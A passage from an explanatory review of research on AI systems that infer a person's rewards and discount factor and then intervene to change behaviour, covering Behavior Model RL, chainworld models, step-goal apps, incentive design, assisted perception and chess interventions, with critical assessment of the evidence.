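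These results depend on strong assumptions. The simulated agents planned perfectly, and the interested party knew T and γ and saw the agent's whole policy after every offer. With a physiotherapy patient, ten rounds could take months. The agents also ignored how their behaviour would affect later offers, whereas a real patient might keep skipping in the hope of a larger bonus. Zhang and Parkes say that a simple rule can still teach a strategic agent if the agent values future rewards enough, which Ana may not. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to partial observations, targets that specify only part of a policy, and strategic agents.

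In *Incentive Decision Processes*, Reddi and Brunskill (2012) consider an agent who thinks only about the present step. Their example is a landlord who pays a tenant's heating bill and offers the tenant money to turn the thermostat down. The least the tenant would take is no more than any offer they accept and higher than any offer they refuse. With ten possible offers, the landlord can only ever have narrowed this amount to one of at most 55 ranges, so a computer can easily plan offers that balance learning against cost. Reddi and Brunskill contrast this with IRL because the landlord can reduce costs without fully identifying the tenant's reward.

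Policy teaching combines IRL and intervention in one procedure, where each offer is also an experiment that improves the next inference. Inference can therefore lead to intervention, and Nofshin and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They acknowledge earlier interventions on rewards and cite a 2022 paper on environment design, the wider field that grew out of policy teaching, though they cite none of Zhang and Parkes's work. They present only the optimisation of interventions on γ as new. Zhang and Parkes's general definition of environment design already allowed changes to γ and the transitions, but they developed their method in detail only for incentives.

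The narrower claim, that IRL by itself does not show how to change anyone's behaviour, still holds. Zhang and Parkes made a similar point in 2008, writing that finding a reward consistent with the behaviour is "insufficient here" because the right incentive depends on the actual size of the agent's rewards. A discount of five dollars will not sell a car, even if the seller has correctly inferred which features the buyer likes. To get from inference to intervention, they had to add a target, a budget, a set of possible payments and the assumption that a payment adds to the agent's existing reward.

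That last assumption is plausible for money, but we have no equally obvious rule for how much imagining the future will raise someone's γ. Relying on money alone can also be wasteful. Over thirty sessions, the physiotherapist would have to pay Cleo the equivalent of at least 37.5 units, and she would probably stop exercising when the payments ended. If the physiotherapist knew that Cleo's problem was a false belief, one convincing conversation might be enough.

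## What does a system that intervenes have to compute?

A system that intervenes on a person has to solve its own decision problem, which includes the person's decision problem. Nofshin and colleagues describe both problems in Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL). For example, the system could be a phone app that chooses, before each physiotherapy session, whether to try to raise the patient's discount factor γ with the imagining exercise, lower the burden of the session, or leave the patient alone.

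### Two decision problems, one inside the other

| | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| State | Progress towards the goal, or having given up | The person's state and last action |
| Actions | Exercise or skip | Raise γ, lower the burden or do nothing |
| Reward | The burden of exercise, the value of recovery, the relief of giving up | A gain if the person reaches the goal, a loss if they give up, a small cost per intervention |
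| Transitions | What exercising and skipping do to progress | How the person responds, and what that does to progress |
| Discount factor | γ, which may be very low | Close to 1 |

In the simulations, the system gets a reward of 1 when the person reaches their stated goal and −50 when they give up. On all other steps, it gets −1 if it intervenes and −0.5 if it doesn't. Because this difference is only half a point, the rewards favor intervening wherever that might stop someone from giving up.

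The system's transitions are the product of two probabilities. If i is the intervention, a the person's next action and s′ the state that follows, then

$$T_{\text{system}}(s', a \mid s, i) = \pi_i(a \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a)$$

The first factor, π_i, is the policy the person follows once the intervention has changed their γ or their burden. The second is the person's transition model. The system could estimate the product of the two by counting what happens after each intervention, without any model of the person. BMRL instead infers the person's rewards, transitions and γ, then solves the person's decision problem to get π_i.

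Inference is one step in a loop. The system draws many candidate descriptions of the person at random and keeps the one that makes the recorded actions and outcomes most probable. It works out the best interventions for that description, applies them, adds the results to the record and starts again. The record includes the person's responses to earlier interventions, so the system can also estimate how well each intervention works on this person.

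Assuming that each intervention lasts for only one step simplifies the system's problem, because the system doesn't have to track the effects of earlier interventions. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models assistants that remind people of facts they have forgotten, instead lets the effects last. It includes the person's state of mind in the system's state, and each reminder changes that state of mind. This seems more realistic for beliefs, since a patient who learns on Monday that the exercises work will probably still know it on Tuesday.

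### The chainworld

A system that has only tens or hundreds of interactions with a person cannot infer very much. The earlier patient with 12 states had 289 unknown numbers in their decision problem. Nofshin and colleagues reduce these to nine with a model they call the chainworld, in which every stage of progress works in nearly the same way:

- Four rewards: r_b for the burden of exercising and r_ℓ for losing progress, both negative, and r_g for reaching the goal and r_d for giving up, both positive.
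- Four probabilities: p_g that exercising moves the person forward one stage, p_ℓ that skipping moves them back one, p_d that skipping leads them to give up, and p_d0, which replaces p_d at the first stage and is at least as large.
- The discount factor γ.

The system must also infer the sizes of its two effects, on γ and on the burden, which makes eleven unknowns in all.

In a chainworld, the person's best plan is either to exercise until they reach the goal or to stop exercising altogether. Each plan has a value that one can write down directly. With d stages still to go, pursuing the goal is worth

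$$V_{\text{goal}} = r_g\, q^{d} + r_b\, \frac{1-q^{d}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad q = \frac{\gamma p_g}{1-\gamma(1-p_g)}$$

The first term is the discounted value of the goal, and the second is the total burden of reaching it. If every session brings progress, q equals γ, but q is smaller if some sessions achieve nothing, because the goal then takes longer to reach.

For a person who has completed n stages, giving up is worth

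$$V_{\text{quit}} = \frac{\gamma p_{d0}\, r_d}{1-\gamma(1-p_{d0})}\, w^{n} + \big(\gamma p_d r_d + p_\ell r_\ell\big)\frac{1-w^{n}}{1-\gamma(1-p_d)}, \qquad w = \frac{\gamma p_\ell}{1-\gamma(1-p_d-p_\ell)}$$

The first term covers people who slide back to the start before they give up. The second covers people who give up along the way, including the unpleasantness of losing progress. If skipping never loses progress and the chance of giving up is the same everywhere, the expression reduces to γp_d r_d / (1 − γ(1 − p_d)).

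### A patient five steps from recovery

Suppose a patient is five steps from recovery and every session moves them one step forward. Recovery is worth 10, a session has a burden of −1, and γ is 0.5. Skipping never loses progress, but each time the patient skips there is a 50% chance that they give up, which is worth 1 to them. The app can raise γ to 0.7 or cut the burden to −0.6. The table gives the value of pursuing the goal from each distance, with the value of giving up in the last row:

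| Steps to recovery | No intervention | γ raised to 0.7 | Burden cut to −0.6 | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.63 | −1.09 | −0.85 | None |
| 4 | −1.25 | −0.13 | −0.50 | None |
| 3 | −0.50 | 1.24 | 0.20 | Raise γ |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.20 | 1.60 | None |
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.40 | None |
| Value of giving up | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.33 | |

The patient exercises when pursuing the goal is worth more than giving up, which without help is true only within two steps of recovery. At three steps, raising the discount factor γ gets the patient to exercise, because pursuing the goal is then worth 1.24 and giving up 0.54. Cutting the burden isn't enough, since pursuing the goal would be worth 0.20, less than the 0.33 for giving up. After one session, the patient is two steps away and continues without help, so only one intervention is needed.

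Raising γ also makes giving up more attractive, because the relief it brings lies in the future. The intervention works only because it raises the value of recovery more than the value of giving up.

Neither intervention works on its own when the patient is four or five steps from the goal. The two together would work from four steps away, where pursuing the goal would be worth 0.88 and giving up 0.54, but in BMRL the system can take only one action at a time. For the patient to start from five steps away, γ would need to be about 0.85.

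When the app makes today's session gentler, the simulated patient naively plans as though all later sessions will be gentler too. A patient who understood that the change applied only to today would value pursuing the goal from three steps away at −0.10 instead of 0.20.

### The three-window policy

Nofshin and colleagues prove that when the person is modeled as a chainworld, the system's best policy divides the person's progress toward the goal into three windows, any of which can be empty. Far from the goal, the system should do nothing because no intervention works well enough. In the middle window, it should intervene. Close to the goal, it should again do nothing because the person no longer needs help. If both interventions work at some stage, the system uses the one with the smaller penalty.

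The middle window can shrink if each intervention reduces the system's reward. Suppose the imagining exercise raised γ to 0.8. It would then work from four steps away, but the patient would need it again at three steps, because γ drops back to 0.5 in between. If two interventions reduce the system's reward by more than the patient's recovery adds, the system should do nothing at four steps, though it may still be worth intervening at three.

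The value of an intervention depends on what the person does afterwards. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) applies this principle to chess, choosing interventions according to how the human player, rather than an ideal one, will continue the game.

In Nofshin and colleagues' model, a patient who skips exercise stays where they are, loses progress or gives up, so waiting never brings them closer to the goal. Nofshin and colleagues nonetheless describe a system with costly interventions as waiting until the person is closer. With the first window, the system never helps a patient who starts five steps away, unless they exercise by chance or something outside the model moves them closer. If skipping can lose progress, delay is also risky with the second window, because a patient whom the app could have helped at three steps may slip back to four, where it can't.

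The best intervention also doesn't always target the most abnormal part of the person's decision problem. Nofshin and colleagues compare two people who are both extremely short-sighted, with a discount factor γ of 0.1. One finds the behaviour very unpleasant, with a burden of −2, and the system can help only at the last step before the goal, by raising γ. The other has a burden of −0.3. The system should lower this person's burden when the goal is four or five steps away, either lower the burden or raise γ at two or three steps, and do nothing at the last step. An expert who always tried to raise the second person's γ would fail at four or five steps, when help matters most.

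### When a wrong model of the person is good enough

Real people are not chainworlds, so Nofshin and colleagues ask when the difference matters. They call two models of a person equivalent if the system's best policy is the same for both, once we match up the models' states and actions. This is a much weaker requirement than recovering the true model, because equivalent models can have different rewards, transitions and discount factors, and can even predict different behaviour.

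For example, consider a second patient who has a γ of 0.4 and values recovery at 15, with the same numbers as the first patient otherwise. This patient also exercises unaided only within two steps of recovery. Raising γ by 0.2 gets the patient to exercise from three steps away too, but cutting the burden by 0.4 doesn't, and neither works from further away. The system should treat the two patients identically, so it doesn't need to determine whether a patient is the more impatient one or the one who values recovery less, which was one of the hardest problems for inference.

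A more extreme pair is a patient who always exercises and a patient who can't be persuaded to exercise. They behave in opposite ways, but their models are equivalent because the system's best policy for both is to do nothing.

The equivalence theorem states that if the best policy for some model of a person has three windows, then some chainworld has the same best policy. The proof shows that one can place the boundaries of the windows anywhere by choosing the chainworld's numbers. The value of the goal sets the distance from which the person acts unaided, and the size of each effect sets the distance from which that intervention works. Nofshin and colleagues then show that several more realistic kinds of model belong to this class:

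- People who become less likely to give up as they get closer to the goal. Psychologists call the rise in motivation near a goal the goal-gradient hypothesis.
- People whose progress has several dimensions, such as joint strength and the ability to do daily tasks, as long as each state has a definite distance from the goal and from giving up.
- People who might drop out for any of several sudden reasons, such as a new injury. A related case has a person who builds up fatigue and can take rest days to recover from it.
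- People on whom the interventions backfire. The system should leave them alone, as it would if the interventions had no effect.

A patient who needs help at the start, manages the middle alone and needs help again near the end would fall outside the class.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable chainworld exists, but not that the system will find it. The system chooses the chainworld that best predicts what the person does, whereas equivalence depends on which interventions the system should make. If the person really is a chainworld, then with enough data the best-predicting chainworld should also be equivalent. For anyone else, it may lead to the wrong interventions, so the theorem needs support from experiments.

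### How well it works on simulated people

Nofshin and colleagues tested BMRL on 200 simulated people for 15 episodes each. An episode ends when the person reaches the goal or gives up. Discount factors (γ) ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, goals were worth 5 to 15, and burdens ranged from −1 to −0.2. For everyone, one intervention raised γ by 0.3 and the other cut the burden by 0.4, which is more than the entire burden for about a quarter of the people. The system did not have access to any of these numbers.

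They compared the chainworld method with five baselines. One intervened at random, one always raised γ, and one always lowered the burden. A model-based learner estimated the system's transitions by counting, and a model-free learner estimated the value of each intervention directly from the rewards that followed. An oracle that knew everything about the person showed the best possible result.

When the simulated people fit the chainworld model exactly, the chainworld method reached the oracle's performance in the fewest episodes. The model-free learner needed at least 100 episodes to do better than chance. The chainworld method kept its advantage when people moved on grids of 18, 40 and 70 squares that were equivalent to chainworlds. On these grids, the model-based learner did no better than random intervention, even after 15 episodes. It has more transitions to estimate as the grid grows,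 while the chainworld still has eleven unknowns.

The harder tests used people who were not equivalent to any chainworld. In nine of these twelve tests, one of the person's numbers varied at random from step to step, as it might with mood. In two, the system measured the person's distance from the goal or from giving up wrongly, and in the last the person chose by softmax. Nofshin and colleagues report that their method beat every baseline in 9 of the 12 tests when the errors were mild, although the averages they print favour it in 10. Some of the results, measured by the system's reward in the sixth episode, were:

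| Error in the model | Mild: chainworld | Mild: best baseline | Severe: chainworld | Severe: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal varies | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| γ varies | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Person chooses by softmax | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Wrong distance to giving up | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Burden varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
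| Wrong distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

The system loses 50 points when a person gives up, so a difference of 10 points would correspond to about one more person in five giving up, if nothing else differed. The gains under mild errors are therefore large. Under severe errors, the chainworld method is ahead on average in seven of the twelve tests, and some of those leads are well within the uncertainty.

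The method fails most clearly when the chainworld has the wrong distance to the goal. In this test, the simulated person moved on a grid of 8 by 5 squares, and the goal was one square away from where the chainworld placed it, or four squares away in the severe version. Even the mild error left the method behind the best baseline. An equally mild error about the distance to giving up did much less harm, so Nofshin and colleagues advise measuring progress towards the goal accurately even if one can't model everything that makes people drop out. An app that tracked joint strength could get the distance to the goal wrong if the patient judged their own recovery by whether they could sleep through the night.

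When the burden varied, every method did badly, including the oracle. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that modeling burden well is particularly important, for example by recording mood. They may be right, but the poor results may partly reflect how much the burden varied. The noise was described as "mild", but it changed every reward by up to 0.5 in either direction. That is at most a tenth of the value of the goal, but at least half of the burden, and for some people more than twice the burden.

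### What the simulations leave out

Nofshin and colleagues did not test human subjects. They state that the chainworld is not a psychologically verified model, and they leave user studies to future work. Trials with people would be needed to find out whether guided imagining raises anyone's γ.

The simulated people never get used to an intervention, though research on digital health shows that repeated prompts lose their effect. A system that expects the tenth badge to work as well as the first will keep sending badges. The simulated people also don't learn. They know from the start how likely exercise is to help, and they never discover that skipping it brings offers of help. The researchers tested each error separately, so the results do not show what happens when a patient has a variable mood, a noisy way of choosing and an unusual idea of progress at once.

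The reported results cover only the simulated people who could reach the goal under the oracle's policy. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, and Nofshin and colleagues found the same ranking when they included everyone. But the scores measure how well each method helps people who can be helped, not what share of all the simulated people the interventions could help.

Repeated episodes also make the task easier than it would be in a clinic. By the sixth episode, the system has data from five episodes in which the same person recovered or gave up. A patient who gives up on physiotherapy may not come back for a second attempt. The first few episodes, when the system has the least data about the person, are therefore the most relevant to real patients.

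### When the person discounts hyperbolically

The main follow-up drops the assumption that people discount exponentially. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) ask whether a system that helps people who discount hyperbolically should model that discounting accurately. The Bellman equation does not hold under hyperbolic discounting, so an accurate model takes far more computation.

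Moore and colleagues simulate a person who chooses between a distant goal worth 1 and a nearer distraction worth less, such as watching television. The system can make the person more far-sighted or do nothing. It can miss a necessary intervention, so that the person ends up at the distraction, or make a needless one, which only annoys the person. Moore and colleagues consider the first mistake worse and look for an exponential discount factor that never causes it.

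Since hyperbolic discounting is steepest over the first step, where it multiplies a reward by 1/(1 + k), a model that applies this reduction at every step can only underestimate the person's patience:

$$\gamma_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

Suppose k is 1, the distraction is available now and the goal is two steps further away. The person values the goal at 1/3, so they need help only if the distraction is worth more than that. With γ_safe at 0.5, the goal's value in the system's model is 0.25. The system never misses a necessary intervention, but it intervenes needlessly when the distraction is worth between 0.25 and 0.33. The usual conversion from hyperbolic to exponential discounting, e^(−k), gives a γ of 0.37 and a goal value of 0.14, which leads to more needless interventions. With a γ of 0.7, the goal's value would be 0.49, and the system would fail to intervene when the distraction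 was worth between 0.33 and 0.49.

The proof requires predictable transitions, no burden and a system that assumes its interventions work as well as possible. Moore and colleagues relaxed these conditions in simulations of 1,000 random problems with 8 to 20 states each, where the system had to learn the transitions as it went. The system that used γ_safe earned more reward than systems that approximated the person's true hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values better overall, but its few errors caused the system to miss more necessary interventions. The hyperbolic system matched the oracle when it was given the true transitions.

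A more accurate model of the person can therefore lead to worse interventions, which fits the idea behind equivalence. But the set-up favoured systems that intervene readily, because every episode began in a state where the person needed help. Moore and colleagues also found that fixing γ at γ_safe worked better, especially in early episodes, than learning γ from behaviour, which is what the original BMRL system does. This comparison is uneven because γ_safe relies on the person's true k, which the learning system did not have. In practice, one would have to estimate k with a questionnaire about choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones.

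The simulated people also never reverse their preferences. They discount hyperbolically when they form a plan but don't reconsider it while carrying it out, so they wouldn't buy a gym membership, planning to exercise, and then go home instead. Moore and colleagues point out that modelling such reversals would allow other interventions, such as helping people commit in advance.

*Personalizing AI Interventions in Multiple Health Behavioral Change Settings* (Marks, Chang and colleagues) extends the approach to people who are trying to change several health habits at once. The first test of BMRL with people is in language learning. Like physiotherapy, language learning requires effort now for a distant benefit, but participants are easier to recruit. *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Nofshin, 2025) describes that study as still under way and gives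 no results.

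## What has happened when systems tried to change how people decide?

Besides Behavior Model RL, researchers have developed several systems that change how people decide, and have tested them on people. Most of these systems changed people's behaviour while the systems were running, but the trials were short. The longest lasted ten weeks, and in several of them people used the system for only a few minutes.

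### Step goals fitted to each walker

The fitness app CalFit comes closest to what a physiotherapist would need, because it infers something about each user's rewards and then acts on it. Every morning it sets a step goal. Zhou, Mintz and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Mobile Fitness Apps using Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person has a natural number of daily steps, b, and dislikes straying from it. A goal g adds a reward for getting closer to the goal, but nothing extra for passing it. On day t, the person therefore takes the number of steps u that maximises

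$$-(u-b)^2 + m_t \min(u-g_t,\,0)$$

Here m_t is how much goals matter to the person that day. If the goal is out of reach, the person walks b + m_t/2 steps. If the goal is between b and b + m_t/2, they walk to the goal and stop. If it is below b, they ignore it. Overnight, m_t shrinks by 15%, but meeting the goal adds a fixed amount μ.

As an invented example, suppose b is 6,000, m starts at 2,000 and μ is 400. If the goal is 10,000 steps, the person walks 7,000 on the first day, misses the goal and cares less about the next one. After a week of misses, they walk about 6,300. If the goal is 7,000, they also walk 7,000 on the first day, but they reach the goal, so the next one can be 7,050, and later goals level off at about 7,300. In this model, the best goal is the highest one the person will reach.

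The app uses IRL to estimate b, m and μ from each user's record of steps and goals, then searches for the sequence of goals that should produce the most steps. By the end of a ten-week pilot with 13 college students, those with personal goals were walking 700 more steps a day than at the start, while those with a fixed goal of 10,000 were walking 1,520 fewer (p = 0.039).

*Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger trial that randomly assigned 64 university staff to the same two kinds of goal. After ten weeks, daily steps had fallen by 390 with personal goals and by 1,350 with the fixed goal. The difference of 960 steps has a 95% confidence interval from 90 to 1,830, so the true benefit could be very small. The researchers attribute the fall in both groups to the starting week, when everyone already had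 goals that rose from 3,000 to 6,000 steps.

The trial shows that personal goals worked better than a fixed goal of 10,000 steps, but not that the inferred model was responsible, because the fixed goal may simply have discouraged people who usually walk much less. A far simpler way to personalise goals is to set each one at the 60th percentile of the person's steps over the last ten days. In an earlier trial that Zhou and colleagues cite, this rule, combined with payments, led to 1,130 more daily steps than a fixed goal after six months. They expected their model to do better than the rule because it had done so in a simulated weight-loss programme, where nearly half the participants lost at least 5% of their weight with model-based goals, compared with about a quarter with percentile goals. But neither of their own trials included a group with percentile goals.

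The researchers removed the app from people's phones after ten weeks, so the trial can't show whether anyone kept walking. They warn that people paid to reach their goals tend to lapse once the payments stop.

In the CalFit pilot, which Nofshin and colleagues cite, a second algorithm chose the goals. This is consistent with the narrow claim that IRL does not itself intervene.

### Incentives for short-sighted players

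CalFit had to estimate how each user responded to goals. In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) instead assumed a model of the person and tested whether incentives designed for that model work on real people. Their method extends policy teaching to people who plan badly. They prove that a designer who treats a short-sighted person as a perfect planner can lose almost all of the achievable benefit.

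Yu and Ho recruited 300 online workers, who each played six games on a 10-by-10 grid, collecting points as they moved. To make the workers short-sighted, Yu and Ho showed them only the points on nearby squares. They modelled this short-sightedness with a discount function that drops to zero after a certain number of steps. One randomly chosen group played the games unaltered. For a second group, an algorithm changed the points on some squares, which could lead workers towards parts of the grid with more points. A third group saw messages offering a bonus for moving in a particular direction.

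The algorithm calculates the smallest bonus that should work in each state. If a person would choose action a but the designer prefers a′, the bonus is the difference between the two as the person sees it:

$$c = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

For Ana, the impatient patient who valued a session at 2 units and its effort at 3, the bonus would be 1 unit.

Changing the points raised the average score by 142.9 and used 73.7 points. The bonuses raised it by 119.2 and used 50.3, so the net gain was about 69 points either way. The short-sighted model correctly predicted 54% of moves in the first two groups and 69% in the bonus group. A model of a far-sighted planner correctly predicted between 33% and 46%. Incentives can therefore work even when the model behind them mispredicts nearly half of a person's moves.

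The experiment was also easier than a clinic would be because Yu and Ho had created the short-sightedness and knew exactly how far each worker could see. They knew what the workers wanted too, because points earned money. They combined their method with IRL to handle unknown rewards and biases, but only in a simulation. Hiding distant rewards also differs from making someone impatient, since a worker who could see those rewards might have cared a great deal about them.

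### Borrowing an expert's rewards

A designer could also infer the reward function of someone who is good at a task and use it to guide everyone else. *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rucker, Watson and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a 15-second computer game in which players touch targets with the cursor. About five targets appear every second, and each vanishes after one second. The researchers wanted players to touch as many as possible, but told them only to earn points.

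Researchers inferred two reward functions from a skilled player, who touched about 60 targets a game, and two from a weak player, who touched about 20. They used these functions to set each target's point value, and filled in the more valuable targets more fully. In the control group, every target was worth one point.

Rucker and colleagues point out that teaching by IRL assumes the learner can pursue the inferred reward, which may not hold for people. A robot can practise with a new reward function for as long as it needs, but these players had 15 seconds to understand one. The researchers cut off extreme values and smoothed sudden changes to make the points easier to follow, so players no longer saw exactly the reward that IRL had inferred.

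Guiding players with one of the skilled player's reward functions made no detectable difference in the second experiment, which assigned 2,021 players to groups at random. Guided players touched 33.4 targets on average, against 33.1 in the control group. The first experiment, with 1,078 players, had seemed to support the idea, with the same reward function giving 35.1 targets against 31.9 (p = 0.035), but the researchers had recruited those groups at different times instead of assigning people at random.

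In the second experiment, only a reward function inferred from the weak player had a significant effect, raising the average to 35.1 (p = 0.034). Rucker and colleagues did not adjust for testing four reward functions, and a standard adjustment would raise the p-value to about 0.14. The skilled player's rewards most likely did little or nothing to help other people.

This result is less surprising given the researchers' simulations, in which a computer trained on the plain one-point rule touched more targets than computers trained on any of the inferred rewards. A different reward could help only if it made good play easier for people to find, and IRL doesn't select rewards for that.

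### Changing what people see

Some systems change the information a person receives and leave their rewards alone. In *Assisted Perception* (2020), Reddy, Levine and Dragan assume that people often act badly because they misjudge their situation. Their assistant changes what the person sees so that the person judges the situation correctly despite their bias, which the assistant can't correct directly.

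If b is the assistant's own belief about the current state and b̂ is its prediction of what the person will believe after seeing an observation o, it shows the person

$$\arg\min_o \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b \,\big\|\, \hat b(\cdot \mid o)\big)$$

For example, if a player perceives a spacecraft's 10-degree tilt as 6 degrees, the assistant displays whatever angle the player will perceive as 10. This works without information about the player's goal, because a correct view of the situation helps with any goal. The researchers' earlier Lunar Lander assistant instead left the display unchanged and translated the player's actions.

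The same 12 people tried the method on four tasks. In two of them, the researchers assumed they knew the person's limitation:

- When the computer revealed an image of a handwritten digit one row at a time, people identified the digit correctly 74.2% of the time if the assistant chose the order of the rows, and 71.7% if the order was random (p < 0.01).
- In a driving game with a delayed picture, the assistant showed a prediction of where the car was now. Players stayed on the road much better (p < 0.001).

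The players could tell the driving picture was delayed but still steered as if it were current, so telling them about the delay would have been useless. A physiotherapist may have the same problem with a patient who knows the exercises work but doesn't do them.

In the other two tasks, the assistant had to infer the limitation from behaviour. In one, a navigation task, people had to work out where they were from descriptions of nearby objects, using a map that left some objects out. The assistant learned from people's moves that they were ignoring the missing objects, and stopped mentioning those objects. People then reached their goal faster than without help (p < 0.01). They also did better than with an assistant that had not learned about the map. This second comparison shows what the inference added, although the researchers had created the gaps in the map themselves.

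In the last task, Lunar Lander, any bias came from the players themselves. The assistant inferred that players underestimated the craft's tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt indicator by a different amount for each player. The craft then stayed more level (p < 0.05). Everyone played without help first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although Reddy and colleagues argue against this because performance jumped as soon as the assistance began.

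As with the translated actions, people kept their biases. Players drew the right conclusion from a misleading dial, and someone who got used to that dial might do worse with an accurate one.

### Explaining a mistake

Unlike a distorted dial, an explanation could leave people with a better understanding of the task. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019) assume that a person who makes a poor move is planning well but has missed part of the reward function. Their system considers versions of the reward function with different parts missing and finds the one that best predicts the person's moves. It then looks for the single missing part that would most improve the person's results, and tells them about it.

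They tested this with 26 people, who each worked with a robot to fill a 6-by-6 grid with coloured blocks. No two blocks of the same colour could share a row or touch. Some moves looked legal but made the puzzle impossible to finish. When a person was about to make such a move, the robot either only warned that it would lead to failure or also explained which rule the person would end up breaking.

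With the bare warning, eight of ten people went ahead and ruined the puzzle. With the explanation, two of ten did. The groups are tiny, but chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. People who heard explanations also rated the robot as more helpful. (The other six people never made a mistake that triggered a warning.)

The explanations probably didn't work by correcting anyone's idea of the reward, because the participants had learned both rules and passed short tests on them before starting. Several people who ignored the unexplained warning said they hadn't trusted it because the robot gave no reason. The explanations may therefore have made people trust the robot's advice more, or made up for their limited planning by showing them a consequence they hadn't foreseen. The study gave both groups warnings from the same system, so it tested the value of explaining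 a warning, not the value of inferring what the person had missed.

### Modelling how beliefs change

To teach someone efficiently, a system needs to predict how their beliefs will change with experience. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues infer this from behaviour in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023). They record people learning to steer an unfamiliar robot arm, and assume each action is close to optimal given what the person believes about the arm at that moment. They then train a neural network to predict how those beliefs change after each movement the person sees.

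The robot plans with this network. The person's current beliefs are part of the state in the robot's own decision problem, and its reward at each step is

$$-\lVert \hat T_t - T \rVert^2 - \lVert a_t - a^h_t \rVert^2$$

The few numbers in T̂_t describe how the person thinks the arm responds, and those in T describe how it really responds. The second term penalizes the robot for carrying out an action a_t that differs from the person's own, aʰ_t. The robot therefore interferes only when the expected benefit to the person's learning outweighs this penalty.

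Tian and colleagues trained the network on 12 people and tested the robot on 10 others. The arm had a hidden tendency to drift in one direction, and people had to guide it around a diamond shape using hand gestures. Each person did this with and without teaching, with a different drift each time, in three runs of about a minute. To teach, the robot exaggerated the drift at first so that people would notice it sooner.

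Over the whole session, people's commands were closer to optimal with teaching than without (p = 0.001). If the robot speeds up learning, its advantage should also grow from the first half of the session to the second, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.098). Participants noticed no difference in how well they performed or understood the arm. The researchers also did not ask anyone to steer the arm alone after being taught, which would have been the most direct test of whether their beliefs had changed.

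Tian and colleagues acknowledge another danger. If a person is short-sighted and the model can't represent short-sightedness, the network will attribute their behaviour to false beliefs they don't hold. The physiotherapist faced the same problem of telling impatience from a false belief, but here the robot may act on the mistake and teach the person the wrong thing.

### Making the future count for more

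None of these trials tried to change a person's discount factor. Psychologists have two well-known techniques that might do it.

One is the imagining exercise described earlier, formally called episodic future thinking. The person pictures a specific event in their own future, such as swimming with their children next summer, in as much detail as possible and keeps it in mind while making a choice.

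The other technique changes only the wording of an offer. Suppose the choice is between $5 today and $8 in a month. The reworded offer is "$5 today and nothing in a month, or nothing today and $8 in a month." People tend to choose the later payment more often when the wording spells out the zeros, which is called the hidden-zero effect. An MDP can't account for this, because a reward of zero adds nothing whatever the monthly discount factor γ is, so the options are worth 5 and 8γ under either wording. If the wording changes someone's choice, either γ depends on what the person is paying attention to or the model has left something out.

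If one of these techniques gets a patient to exercise, the cause could be a higher γ or a change in reward. Imagining a swim next summer, for example, might make the person want it more. Varying the delay could distinguish these explanations. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the value of a reward three steps away by 1.4 and of one ten steps away by 3.2, whereas a stronger desire for the reward would multiply both by the same factor.

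The simulations of Behavior Model RL assumed that an intervention raises γ by 0.3. The trials described here provide no evidence for or against that figure. A study of choices between sums of money wouldn't be enough to support it, because a patient could become more willing to wait for money and still skip exercise sessions. A study would need to count the sessions the patient completed, and keep counting after the imagining exercises had ended.

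### Replacing a single choice

A system can also occasionally make a choice for a person without changing their rewards, beliefs or discount factor. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan and colleagues study when a computer should do this for a chess player and which move it should make.

The obvious answer is to play the best move whenever the player is about to make a bad one. But the best move may lead to a position that only an expert could handle. Let π be the player's own policy. The benefit of making move a in position s, and then leaving the player to finish the game, is

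$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

V^π(s) is the result we expect if the player continues alone, and Q^π(s, a) is the result we expect if the computer plays move a and the player then continues alone. Suppose the player would win 45% of the time without help. A sacrifice would win 95% of the time if followed by perfect play, but only 40% of the time if this player finishes the game. A quiet move would win 70% of the time with perfect play and 55% with this player. The computer should choose the quiet move because it raises this player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, while the sacrifice lowers it by 5.

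Both quantities use the result of the game as the reward, because the researchers chose it as the measure of success, and leave out the player's own reward. The player might care more about playing stylishly than about winning, but that makes no difference if we can already predict their moves. Narayanan and colleagues could therefore skip IRL and train a neural network on 256 million positions from online games to imitate players of different strengths.

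This shortcut works because the computer changes one move without changing how the player chooses the others. Raising a patient's γ would change the policy itself, and a record of the old policy doesn't show what the new one will be. Behavior Model RL predicts the new policy from the person's rewards, transitions and discount factor, so it has to infer them.

For the same reason, the chess rule is exactly right only if the computer steps in once. After several interventions, the rest of the game no longer follows the player's policy alone. In simulations, weak players still did better with the rule than with moves from Stockfish, a leading chess engine, when the computer made up to half of their moves. Strong players did better with the rule only when the computer made up to about 5% of their moves. With a single intervention, the rule's advantage over Stockfish was small, at just over 2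 percentage points for weak players and 0.3 for strong ones.

Narayanan and colleagues then tested the rule with 20 club players, who played 600 games in total. Each game began just after a move chosen by the new rule, by Stockfish or by an ordinary human player. Detecting differences of 2 points could have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers selected positions where they expected the new rule to beat both alternatives by at least 20 points.

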